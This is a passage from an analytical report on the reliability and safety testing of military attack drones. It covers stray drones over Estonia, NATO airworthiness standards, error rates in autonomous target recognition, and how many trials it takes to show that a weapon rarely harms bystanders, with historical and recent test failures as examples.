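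Besides jamming, Herem lists possible causes including mistakes in programming the route, technical faults and physical damage from Russian air defences. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives* mainly blames Russian defensive measures, especially electronic warfare. That may well be right for most of the drones, but investigators have published little evidence about individual flights.

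Herem said that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia over the same period. If the total was 3,000, about 1.3 per cent entered Estonian airspace and 0.2 per cent fell there. Estonia's radars detect drones below 100 metres only intermittently, so Estonia may have missed some. The figures also leave out drones that strayed into other countries or hit the wrong place in Russia.

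The lack of reported casualties is weak evidence that stray drones are safe, because Estonia has only about 30 people per square kilometre. If all six drones had exploded and each had endangered everyone within 30 metres, they would have put about 0.5 people at risk in total, on average. The same six explosions in a district with 3,000 people per square kilometre would have put about 50 at risk.

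Stray drones burden other countries even when they hit nothing. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that NATO scrambled jets on 11 November after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, and that people in three countries received alerts to take shelter. Herem estimated that Estonia would need more than 1,000 people to keep its means of destroying drones ready around the clock.

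### Accidents and deliberate incursions

It can be hard to tell a stray drone from one sent on purpose. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night. The Polish government called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course.

One jammer can divert a whole group of drones, so the number that strayed does not show whether they were routed deliberately. Estonia's 39 arrived on only 12 days, which is consistent with a common-cause failure, but Ukraine also launches its drones in waves. Ukraine has told Estonia that it did not deliberately route drones through Estonian airspace, and Herem said that nothing found in the surviving parts had contradicted this. Such parts can be misleading, however, because after a successful spoofing attack the drone's own log may show it on the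 correct route.

Some cases can't be confidently placed in either category. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes a drone that flew towards the Estonian city of Narva on 1 September and turned back before the border. Half an hour later, another entered the south-east of the country and left without causing damage. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia sent an interceptor drone after an intruder on 27 November, but the interceptor returned without identifying the intruder's origin.

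### How aviation standards scale with weight

In peacetime, aviation authorities already allow lighter uncrewed aircraft to fail more often than heavier ones, because lighter aircraft usually do less damage when they crash. NATO has two airworthiness standards for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft that regularly share airspace with other traffic. STANAG 4671 covers those between 150 and 20,000 kilograms, and STANAG 4703 covers lighter ones.

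NATO's *STANAG 4671* sets limits for individual failures and defines a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens less than once in a million flight hours. When current technology cannot meet these limits, an aircraft may still qualify if all its catastrophic failures together occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours.

For lighter aircraft, NATO's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014) varies the total with take-off weight W in kilograms. Between 15 and 150 kilograms, the permitted rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour is

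P = 0.0015 / W.

| Take-off weight | Catastrophic failures allowed per flight hour | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 kg | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 kg | 3 in 100,000 | about 33,000 |
| 150 kg | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |

Under this formula, an aircraft that weighs half as much may fail twice as often, so the average weight of aircraft crashing per hour flown stays at 1.5 grams. The allowed failure rate stops rising below 15 kilograms. If the formula continued, a one-kilogram drone could fail 15 times as often as the standard allows.

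Both standards are concerned mainly with people on the ground, since nobody is aboard. They define catastrophic failure to include flight outside the planned area, so straying across a border can count even if the drone lands in an uninhabited place. The light standard does not apply in full to aircraft that would hit the ground with less than 66 joules of energy, because studies of blunt injuries suggest that such an impact should not kill an unprotected person. A one-kilogram drone reaches 66 joules after falling about seven metres. NATO's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2023), the current edition, keeps the same weight limit and energy threshold.

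Weight is only a rough guide to harm. In *A Review of System Safety Failure Probability Objectives for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Clothier and Wu (2012) criticised a draft civil rule that treated every failure to continue safe flight as capable of killing several people. They argued that the actual risk depends on how many people are below, whether they have shelter, and how much energy the aircraft carries. NATO's light standard makes some allowance for this by letting authorities approve aircraft for use over sparsely populated areas even if they miss some requirements. But that allowance assumes the aircraft stays over those areas, and a navigation failure can take it elsewhere.

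The light standard does not relax its software requirements in the same way. Software whose failure could be catastrophic should normally meet level B, the second strictest of five levels used in civil aviation, whether the aircraft weighs 20 kilograms or 140. Designers can justify a lower level with safeguards such as independent backup systems.

### Adding a warhead

An armed drone's weight is a poor guide to the harm it can do in a crash. Suppose a 15-kilogram drone endangers people over five square metres when it crashes unarmed, but its warhead endangers everyone within 15 metres, an area of about 700 square metres. A crash with the warhead would then threaten about 140 times as many people. To keep the risk the same, the drone could fail only once in 1.4 million hours instead of once in 10,000. That limit is much stricter than the total failure rate NATO allows for an unarmed aircraft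 ten times its weight.

The 66-joule threshold fails for the same reason. A kilogram of TNT releases about four million joules, however gently the drone carrying it comes down.

NATO's STANAG 4671 excludes the carriage and release of weapons, deliberate interference with the control link, navigation requirements, and flight that the crew cannot predict. A later edition, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2019), keeps these exclusions. An autonomous attack drone that is being jammed could fall under all four. The older edition allows an armed aircraft to qualify if its inactive weapon functions are sufficiently separate from the rest of the system, but it leaves the danger from active weapons to national authorities.

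It would be unreasonable to apply the peacetime limits unchanged in a war. At one catastrophic failure per 100,000 flight hours, 5,000 five-hour flights would produce an average of 0.25 catastrophic failures, while 39 drones entered Estonia alone. Ukraine could not meet that limit against Russian jamming and still attack Russian ports with cheap drones. It still makes sense to match reliability to the likely harm, but the calculation has to include the warhead and the people the drone might reach if it strays.

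If a drone has a good fuze, much of the case for a lower reliability standard can still hold, because until the warhead arms, a stray drone is not much more dangerous than an unarmed one of the same weight. A long-range drone could therefore arm its warhead only near its target. But if the fuze relies on the drone's calculated position, a navigation error can arm the warhead over the wrong town. Requiring the camera to recognise the target area as well would reduce that risk, though in snow or fog more drones would reach their targets with unarmed warheads.

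## Errors in recognising targets

A drone that reaches the right place can still attack the wrong object. Whether anyone can prevent this depends on what its software does. Some software stays locked on to an object the pilot has chosen, some suggests objects to the pilot, and some selects a target unaided. Press reports often fail to distinguish between these functions. Axe, for example, calls Ukraine's newest attack drones autonomous, but describes lock-on software that finishes an attack after the operator loses contact.

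### Lock-on, suggestion and selection

With lock-on, the pilot picks an object on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. The simplest trackers store a patch of pixels and look for the closest match in each new frame. If a truck drives into shadow, the patch changes, and the lock may slip to a bush or to the next truck. The Fourth Law's newer software recognises the vehicle itself, which helps it keep the lock through shadows and tree lines, according to the Kyiv Independent. The pilot can notice and correct a slipped lock only while the video link works. If the pilot locks on to an ambulance by mistake, the software will still guide the drone accurately to it.

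Lock-on can also start from photographs. In a trial in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent watched, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle, and a cheap attack drone called the D4 used the pictures to find it. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. A person had chosen the car, but the D4 had to find it without help, so it might have locked onto a similar car nearby.

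With target suggestion, the software first marks objects on the video, and the pilot then decides which to attack. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* (“Found it, hit it”) quotes an enthusiastic description from October 2026, in which the pilot may not even see the target, but the software picks it up from a kilometre away and draws a box around it. This is useful, but a pilot who can't make out the object can't check the suggestion. Flying closer gives a better view but uses more battery, and may bring the drone within range of a jammer.

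The pilot's skill matters too. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That greatly helps an army short of pilots, but someone with so little training will probably catch fewer of the software's mistakes than an experienced pilot would.

When a drone's software selects the target, the drone attacks without human approval. An operator might be able to cancel the attack over a working radio link, but some of these drones carry no radio.

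| Function | Typical errors | Who can catch them |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-on | Pilot picks the wrong object; lock slips to another object | Pilot, until the link fails |
| Suggestion | Software marks a civilian vehicle or overlooks a military one | Pilot, if the picture is clear enough |
| Selection | Software attacks a civilian vehicle, a decoy or friendly troops | Usually nobody after launch |

The useful checks on a drone that selects its own targets come before launch, when testers measure its errors and commanders choose where to send it.

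### What a cheap camera and processor can do

A recogniser needs enough pixels on an object to identify it. A common rule of thumb for human observers is that two pixels across an object's smaller dimension are enough to notice it, about eight to tell a tank from a truck, and about thirteen to tell one model of tank from another. Software can need somewhat fewer or more pixels than a person. The table gives the number of pixels across an object three metres high in a camera image 640 pixels wide.

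| Distance | Wide lens (90 degrees) | Narrow lens (20 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1 | 5 |
| 500 m | 2 | 11 |
| 100 m | 10 | 54 |

With the wide lens, the drone has to come within about 120 metres of an object before it spans eight pixels in the image. At 90 kilometres an hour, that leaves five seconds to classify the object and steer. The narrow lens extends the range to almost 700 metres, but at 100 metres it shows a strip of ground only 35 metres wide, which makes it hard to fly with. Differences in lenses and cameras could therefore explain much of the disagreement over whether drones can recognise targets from a kilometre away.

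A sharper camera helps only if the processor can handle the larger pictures quickly enough. Software on small processors often shrinks each picture before analysing it. Shrinking a picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 reduces a vehicle 12 pixels high to 4 pixels, which removes most of the benefit of the better camera. Developers also compress the recognition model, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of its connections. This makes it faster but can make it less accurate, particularly on small or unusual objects.

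Better processors are available, but they are expensive relative to these drones. The Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that investigators have found in several Russian weapons, costs a few hundred dollars, while The Fourth Law's module costs $70. Russia's Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, originally cost about $300, so a Jetson Orin could double its price.

Training data is another weakness. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, which can include footage from their own operations or from social media. Small models suit cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. But much of the footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on it could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian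 one, or a soldier from a civilian. Combat footage also mostly shows things that pilots wanted to attack, so the training data may include thousands of armoured vehicles but very few civilian vehicles such as school buses.

Better cameras and more data would solve only part of this problem, because some differences are not visible. Axe shows a Ukrainian Hornet drone about to strike a Russian van, and a van full of ammunition looks much like a van full of bread. An operator may know from other intelligence that only the Russian army uses a certain road, but recognition software that works from the picture alone does not have that information.

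### When most vehicles are civilian

Even good recognition software will flag many false targets if real ones are rare. Suppose the software on a group of drones examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 19 military vehicles (95 per cent of 20) and about 20 civilian ones (2 per cent of 980). If the drones attack everything the software flags, slightly more than half the attacks will be on civilian vehicles.

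In general, if a share b of the vehicles is military, and the software flags a share s of the military vehicles and a share f of the civilian ones, the share of flagged vehicles that are military is

bs / [bs + (1 − b)f].

The result depends heavily on b, the base rate. The same software would be right about 98 per cent of the time if half the vehicles were military, but only 19 per cent of the time if five in 1,000 were. A manufacturer that tests its recogniser on equal numbers of tanks and cars will therefore get an excellent result that does not apply to a busy road.

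Overall accuracy is also misleading. The software in the example classifies about 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could advertise it as 98 per cent accurate. A program that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate too, because 980 of the vehicles are civilian.

Developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent for nine in ten flagged vehicles to be military, without missing more military vehicles. A pilot can achieve much the same result by rejecting 90 per cent of the false suggestions and 5 per cent of the correct ones, which leaves 18 military vehicles and two civilian ones. A pilot who approves every suggestion, perhaps because the picture is too poor to judge, does not improve the result.

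Commanders can also improve the base rate by restricting where the drone searches. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map drawn by a human. If such a map confined the search to ground where nine vehicles in ten are military, the software in the example would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. This works only while the drone stays inside the area and civilians stay out of it.

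Changed conditions make the figures worse. Suppose snow on the vehicles reduces the share of military vehicles found to 80 per cent and raises the false-alarm rate to 4 per cent. The software then flags 16 military vehicles and 39 civilian ones, so only 29 per cent of the vehicles it flags are military. A test that used only summer footage would not have measured either change.

The chance of a false attack also depends on how the software combines frames. A drone's camera takes many pictures of each vehicle as the drone approaches. If the software has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each frame, and one alarm is enough to trigger an attack, 30 independent frames give about a 3 per cent chance of a false attack. Requiring several alarms in a row greatly reduces errors caused by random noise, but does little to prevent an attack on a tractor that resembles an armoured vehicle in every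 frame.

### Where users set the threshold

A higher confidence threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed targets. The table compares three invented thresholds on the same 1,000 vehicles, only 20 of which are military.

| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 980 (0.2%) | 88% |
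| Medium | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20 of 980 (2%) | 49% |
| Low | 19.8 of 20 (99%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 17% |

Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones at $1,000 each, and each finds one of these vehicles and hits whatever it attacks. The high threshold gives 14 hits on military vehicles at about $71,000 per hit. The low threshold gives almost 20 at about $51,000 per hit. An army that counts only hits on military vehicles will prefer the low threshold, although it means attacking 98 civilian vehicles instead of two. By that measure, having no threshold would be best, because attacking every vehicle guarantees all 20 hits.

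A more general rule shows what expendability has to do with this. Let q be the probability that the object is a real target, V the value of hitting one, H the cost that the user assigns to a wrong attack, and r the value of holding fire and keeping the drone. Attacking is worthwhile if

qV − (1 − q)H > r,

or equivalently if

q > (r + H) / (V + H).

An army that counts only hits sets H to zero, so it attacks whenever q is greater than r/V. If hitting a vehicle is worth $100,000 and the drone is an attritable one worth $20,000 that could fly home, the army should attack only when the chance of a real target is above 20 per cent. An expendable drone that is about to run out of battery is worth nothing if it holds fire, so the army has a reason to attack at any probability above zero. To require 90 per cent certainty from such a drone, the army would have to count the harm of a wrong attack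 as nine times the value of a hit.

Expendability therefore removes one ordinary reason for caution, but only when the drone could not go on to find a better target. Suppose a drone has enough endurance to pass 50 vehicles, one of them military, and attacks the first vehicle its software flags. With the high threshold, it hits the military vehicle 67 per cent of the time. With the low threshold, it does so only 20 per cent of the time, because it usually destroys itself on a civilian vehicle first. The owner of a long-endurance drone has a selfish reason to set a high threshold, while the owner of an FPV drone with a minute of battery left does not.

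The confidence score can also be a poor guide to q. If developers train software on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, a score of 90 per cent may be accurate for that mixture. Where only 2 per cent of vehicles are military, the same score means a probability of about 16 per cent that the vehicle is military. An officer who sets the threshold at 90 per cent, expecting nine attacks in ten to be aimed at military vehicles, could be badly wrong.

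### Russian and Ukrainian drones that select targets

Russia has probably used drones that select their own targets in combat, and Ukraine has said it is testing them. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the Russian side, based on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel.

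| Drone | Who chooses the object it attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Russian V2U | Software | Used in combat |
| Standard Russian Molniya | Operator | Mass use |
| Russian Molniya with a Jetson Orin | Operator chooses the site, software the object | Experimental use in combat |
| Russian Lancet | Operator | Wide use |
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Operator | Mass use |
| Ukrainian systems in Crimea | Software | Under test |

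The best evidence that the V2U can operate without human control is that the drones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communications. Those intercepted in June and July had mobile-network modems, so an operator could have had some control over them. The later drones had a Jetson Orin computer, which reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection program. Bondar writes that the V2U recognises objects by their shape, motion and contrast rather than by category, but YOLOv5 normally assigns each object to a category, so it is unclear how finely the V2U distinguishes between targets.

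The standard Molniya does not classify objects, according to Bondar. Its guidance follows a moving object that stands out from the background, once an operator has locked on to it. If the lock slips from an armoured vehicle to a bus, the software cannot detect the mistake. The Lancet may be less autonomous than its reputation suggests. One operator said that an AI feature takes over in the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied a video of a Lancet hitting a naval drone thought that a person had probably steered it.

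By the summer of 2026 Russia was also using Molniyas that chose objects for themselves. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukraine said Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. If the tests succeed, cost is unlikely to prevent wider use. Bondar cites a report of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches and 400 Lancet launches in September 2025. Adding a $500 computer to each of those Molniyas would have cost about $1.1 million, roughly the price of 22 Lancets.

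Ukraine's position is less clear. Its officials still maintain that humans decide whether to use lethal force, as Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reported in October 2026. But Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Less than a year earlier, the Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose targets, because they fly over so many civilians. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

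### Recorded mistakes

A recognition error does not seem to have caused the most widely reported deaths from a drone of this kind. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent it to that station and that its software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks, so the software may have recognised them correctly but steered badly.

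It is also debatable whether the drone was fully autonomous, although *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and others described it that way. A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose among the objects there. Under the American definition, an operator may select a particular group of targets, and the tanks at one station could count as such a group. But that argument would fail if the drone was free to attack any propane tank it passed on the way.

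The evidence that the drone worked without an operator is fairly strong but indirect. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found no antennas on the drones they examined, and an unencrypted computer contained terrain images and code showing which objects the software was supposed to attack. However, the two wrecks that Ukrainian officials showed to reporters were not from the drone that killed the three people.

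An incident in May 2025 looks more like a mistake in target selection. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves. But V2Us recovered that summer still had modems, so an operator may have intervened. It is also unclear whether the software misclassified the civilians as soldiers or didn't distinguish between the two, as would happen if it was trained only to detect people and vehicles.

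Accounts of the casualties also seem inconsistent. In April 2026 Bondar wrote that Russia was continuing to develop the V2U despite civilian casualties. In August, The Insider quoted Bondar calling the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from an autonomous Russian drone. Both statements could be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or poorly documented deaths.

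The clearest example of a drone mistaking a decoy or a pile of debris for a target is still the Lancet that turned away from an armoured vehicle in January 2024. Cases in which software chose to attack friendly troops are harder to find, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. A drone with no radio sends back no video, and it destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. Unless another drone is watching, its owner may never learn what it hit. Investigators learned about the Zaporizhzhia drones largely because some failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts much of its software to stop Russia copying it, which would also make it harder for outsiders to investigate a Ukrainian drone's mistakes.

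### Would a tired pilot do better?

None of this proves that software makes more mistakes than pilots. An FPV pilot may be exhausted, under fire and looking at a picture full of static. Software on the drone analyses the picture before the radio link degrades it, and can keep working in the last seconds of flight, when the pilot often loses the signal. CSIS adds that recognition software can reduce errors caused by fatigue, stress and differences in skill, and can detect some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. If a pilot would mistake 4 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones and the software only 2 per cent, using the software would halve these errors.

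That comparison assumes that the pilot and the software examine the same vehicles. Pilots often fly to a target that a reconnaissance drone has already found, so they may look at only five civilian vehicles on the way. If they mistake 4 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, they make an average of 0.2 errors per flight. Software that searches a road with 100 civilian vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of them for targets makes two errors. Software with half a pilot's error rate can therefore cause more harm if an army uses it to search places where it would not have sent a pilot.

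Drones running the same program share its errors, whereas different pilots make different mistakes. But a developer who discovers an error can correct it in every drone with one update, while correcting a mistake among pilots is much harder.

A fair test would give pilots and software the same flights, with the software working from the original video and the pilots from the picture they would actually receive. Some of the pilots should be near the end of a long shift. The flights would have to take place in several seasons and include decoys, friendly vehicles and civilian traffic in realistic proportions. Observers on the ground would record what each object was. Researchers could then compare false alarms at the same hit rate, since otherwise the pilots or the software could have fewer false alarms just by attacking less. They should also test pilots working with software, because a pilot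 who trusts its suggestions too much may do worse than one who works alone.

Ukraine's hundreds of thousands of videos of confirmed strikes provide some of the footage needed to measure recognition errors. But they mostly show what pilots attacked, and measuring false alarms also requires footage of vehicles that pilots did not attack.

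## How many tests it takes to show a weapon is safe enough

Testers can roughly estimate a drone's hit rate in an afternoon, but they need far more flights to show that it rarely attacks the wrong thing.

### The number of clean trials

Suppose a weapon fails with probability q on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Testers want a weapon this bad to have only a small chance of passing. If they want confidence C, that chance must be no more than 1 − C:

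(1 − q)^n ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − q).

Confidence of 95 per cent means that a weapon with failure rate q or worse would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a weapon that passed is safe is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely the weapon was to be safe before testing.

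| Claim about the failure rate | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost with $1,000 drones | Cost with $100,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 90% | 7 | $7,000 | $700,000 |
| Below 10% | 95% | 29 | $29,000 | $2.9 million |
| Below 1% | 95% | 299 | $299,000 | $29.9 million |
| Below 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | $3 million | $300 million |

At 95 per cent confidence, n is roughly 3/q, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials. In the earlier example, a drone needs to meet a limit of about 0.14 per cent to match the missile's total harm, and showing that it does would take about 2,100 trials.

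These are the smallest possible numbers because they assume no failures. With one failure, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support a failure rate below 1 per cent. A weapon also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time.

Buyers can compare costs with shorter trials. A trial of about 81 launches will usually measure a 30 per cent hit rate to within ten percentage points, which is accurate enough to show that a $1,000 drone costs less per hit than a $100,000 missile.

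The formula also assumes that each trial gives the weapon a realistic chance to fail. Even 2,995 flights over an empty range on a clear day would not show whether the drone attacks buses or how it performs in snow. If one combat flight in ten would meet a civilian vehicle, testers can learn more from each flight by putting such a vehicle in front of every test drone. After 299 encounters without an attack, they can claim a harm rate below 1 per cent per encounter, or 0.1 per cent per launch. Both figures cover only civilian vehicles, and the per-launch figure no longer holds if the army later sends the drone along a busier road.

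### Why cheap weapons are easier to test

The drones for 2,995 trials cost about $3 million, while the same number of missiles would cost about $300 million. The $3 million adds $15 to the price of each of the 200,000 drones planned under the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme. If crews and other launch costs came to $2,000 per flight, the total would rise to about $9 million, or $45 per drone. Testers can also recover and reuse many of the drones that fly without warheads.

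Expendable drones have a strong advantage in safety testing because they are cheap enough to launch the thousands of times it can take to show that they will avoid harming bystanders. Firing 2,995 missiles to test for an error that occurs once in a thousand launches would be too expensive.

Cheap drones lower the cost of testing only when trials use up weapons. Independent analysts, realistic targets and jamming equipment cost about the same regardless of the drone's price. The Pentagon also cut the staff of its operational testing office in 2025.

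### The Mark 14 torpedo

The United States entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly tested against real targets. In *H-008-3*, a US Navy history, Cox (2017) attributes the lack of live tests to the cost of each torpedo (about $160,000 in modern money), a limited budget and factories that could not make enough torpedoes.

The navy fired the Mark 14 many times on its range at Newport, Rhode Island, but crews replaced the warhead with a liquid-filled exercise head so that the torpedo would float at the end of its run and could be reused. In fleet exercises, they set it to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either. The torpedo's secret magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's hull, sank an old submarine in a test in May 1926. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the navy's Bureau of Ordnance,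 the navy never repeated that destructive test before the war.

These economies hid several faults. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, partly because designers had made the warhead heavier without changing the exercise head to match. The depth recorder on the test range did not show the error because it and the torpedo's own depth control both sat where the water pressure was misleading, so they gave the same wrong depth.

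US submarines in the Pacific had fired over 800 torpedoes by the time net tests in the summer of 1942 proved that the torpedoes ran too deep. Once crews corrected the depth, they found that the magnetic exploder often went off too early. When they switched it off, they discovered that the firing pin could jam on a direct hit. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. According to Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, the three faults had masked one another, and the navy took 21 months from the start of the war to fix them all.

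At Cox's price, those 800 torpedoes cost about $128 million. A realistic test would have shown the depth fault almost at once, since it affected nearly every torpedo. Another 29 live shots, for about $4.6 million, would have given a 95 per cent chance of revealing any fault that affected one torpedo in ten.

Secrecy, as well as expense, contributed to the poor testing. Budget cuts affected the magnetic exploder less than other underwater weapons, but the Bureau of Ordnance kept it so secret that the fleet did not know it existed until 1941. Officials also explained away warnings. In a 1938 exercise, half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned and several came up covered in mud from the seabed, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

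Cheaper torpedoes would have removed the navy's main financial reason for avoiding live tests, but the navy would still have trusted a faulty depth recorder. An army could make a similar mistake if it tested thousands of $1,000 drones by flying them without warheads over an empty range.

### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon's trials of small attack drones are large for weapons tests, but they are mainly competitions to decide which drones to buy. The first, Gauntlet 1, began at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that about 100 military personnel, each with two hours' training, flew the drones against stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away and searched for targets in an urban area. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* gives a total of roughly 800 sorties in two weeks. The long-range flights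 took place without jamming, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*.

In Gauntlet 2, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All 11 types in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*), but officials announcing the results said that only 24 per cent of the drones reached 10 kilometres.

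The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts drones and the second counts types. A type may have been counted as reaching 15 kilometres even if only one of its drones did. If each type had 20 attempts and each drone still had only a 24 per cent chance, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that all 11 types succeeded at least once. But the distance was 50 per cent longer, and the conditions were meant to be much harder. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*, published before the event, described plans for continuous jamming, moving targets and night missions, with four days' training for operators. The drones had very likely improved, although the two figures don't show by how much.

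The 1,858 sorties average about 81 per drone type, which is enough for a useful estimate of each type's hit rate but not for a precise ranking. Testers would need about 350 flights of each type to reliably distinguish one that hits 60 per cent of the time from one that hits 70 per cent.

We can learn very little about rare harm from 81 flights. If a drone completed all 81 without attacking anything it shouldn't, its harm rate could still be as high as about 3.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, the winner of the close-quarters trials. If the military used them all, a harm rate of 3.6 per cent would mean about 500 harmful events. The true rate could be far lower, but 81 flights are too few to show it. Pooling the flights of all 23 types would lower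 the limit to 0.16 per cent, but a clean record for one company's software is not evidence that another company's software is safe.

Human operators also took part. Neros says that its winning drone, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, which makes it semi-autonomous in that mode. Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range trials, called its drones' performance "precise, autonomous engagement", but operators flew those missions too. A clean flight is therefore evidence about the pilot and software together. If an update let the software choose the target, the army could not assume that the harm rate would stay the same.

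The scores for Gauntlet 1 covered strike accuracy, set-up time, time to find the target, the operators' opinions and the company's ability to manufacture the drone. These are sensible measures for buying a weapon that a pilot will fly, but they do not include false alarms, which a trial of target selection would have to count.

Warheads played only a small part in Gauntlet 1. Live ammunition was optional, and the companies' own pilots flew the missions that used it. If 10 per cent of warheads failed to explode, as they did in Jajcay's FPV team in Ukraine, there would be about a 35 per cent chance of seeing no duds in ten live shots.

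Buying many types of drone makes it less practical to test each one thoroughly. Each winner of Gauntlet 1 was due to receive an order for at most 2,500 drones, fewer than the 2,995 flights needed to support a claim that the harm rate is below 0.1 per cent. For Neros's order of 14,000, the same trial would take about one flight for every five drones. Variety protects an army from a single fault affecting all its drones, but it spreads the test flights across more designs.

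### Crashes in other American trials

American trials of more expensive autonomous systems have also gone wrong. In August 2025 David Jeans of Reuters described two accidents with US Navy drone boats. In a July test off California, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but declined medical attention.

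A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Testing each part separately could easily miss this kind of fault, because the parts may work until they have to exchange data.

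The July collision also shows a limit of fail-safe design. Stopping is normally safe for a boat that has lost its instructions, but only if nearby boats can avoid it. A separate incident in May 2025 ended better. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions.

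Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. In January 2025, one of the company's Ghost drones spun out of control during an army exercise in Germany and landed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor, which it said it had fixed.

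Anduril called these failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that failures are an intentional part of development. This is reasonable, because a drone that never fails in testing has probably not been tested very hard. But outsiders need to know the number of flights and failures to judge the drone's reliability. Two crashes in 300 comparable flights would support a crash rate below about 2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Reuters could not find out how many Altius tests had failed. Anduril said that the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results of those flights.

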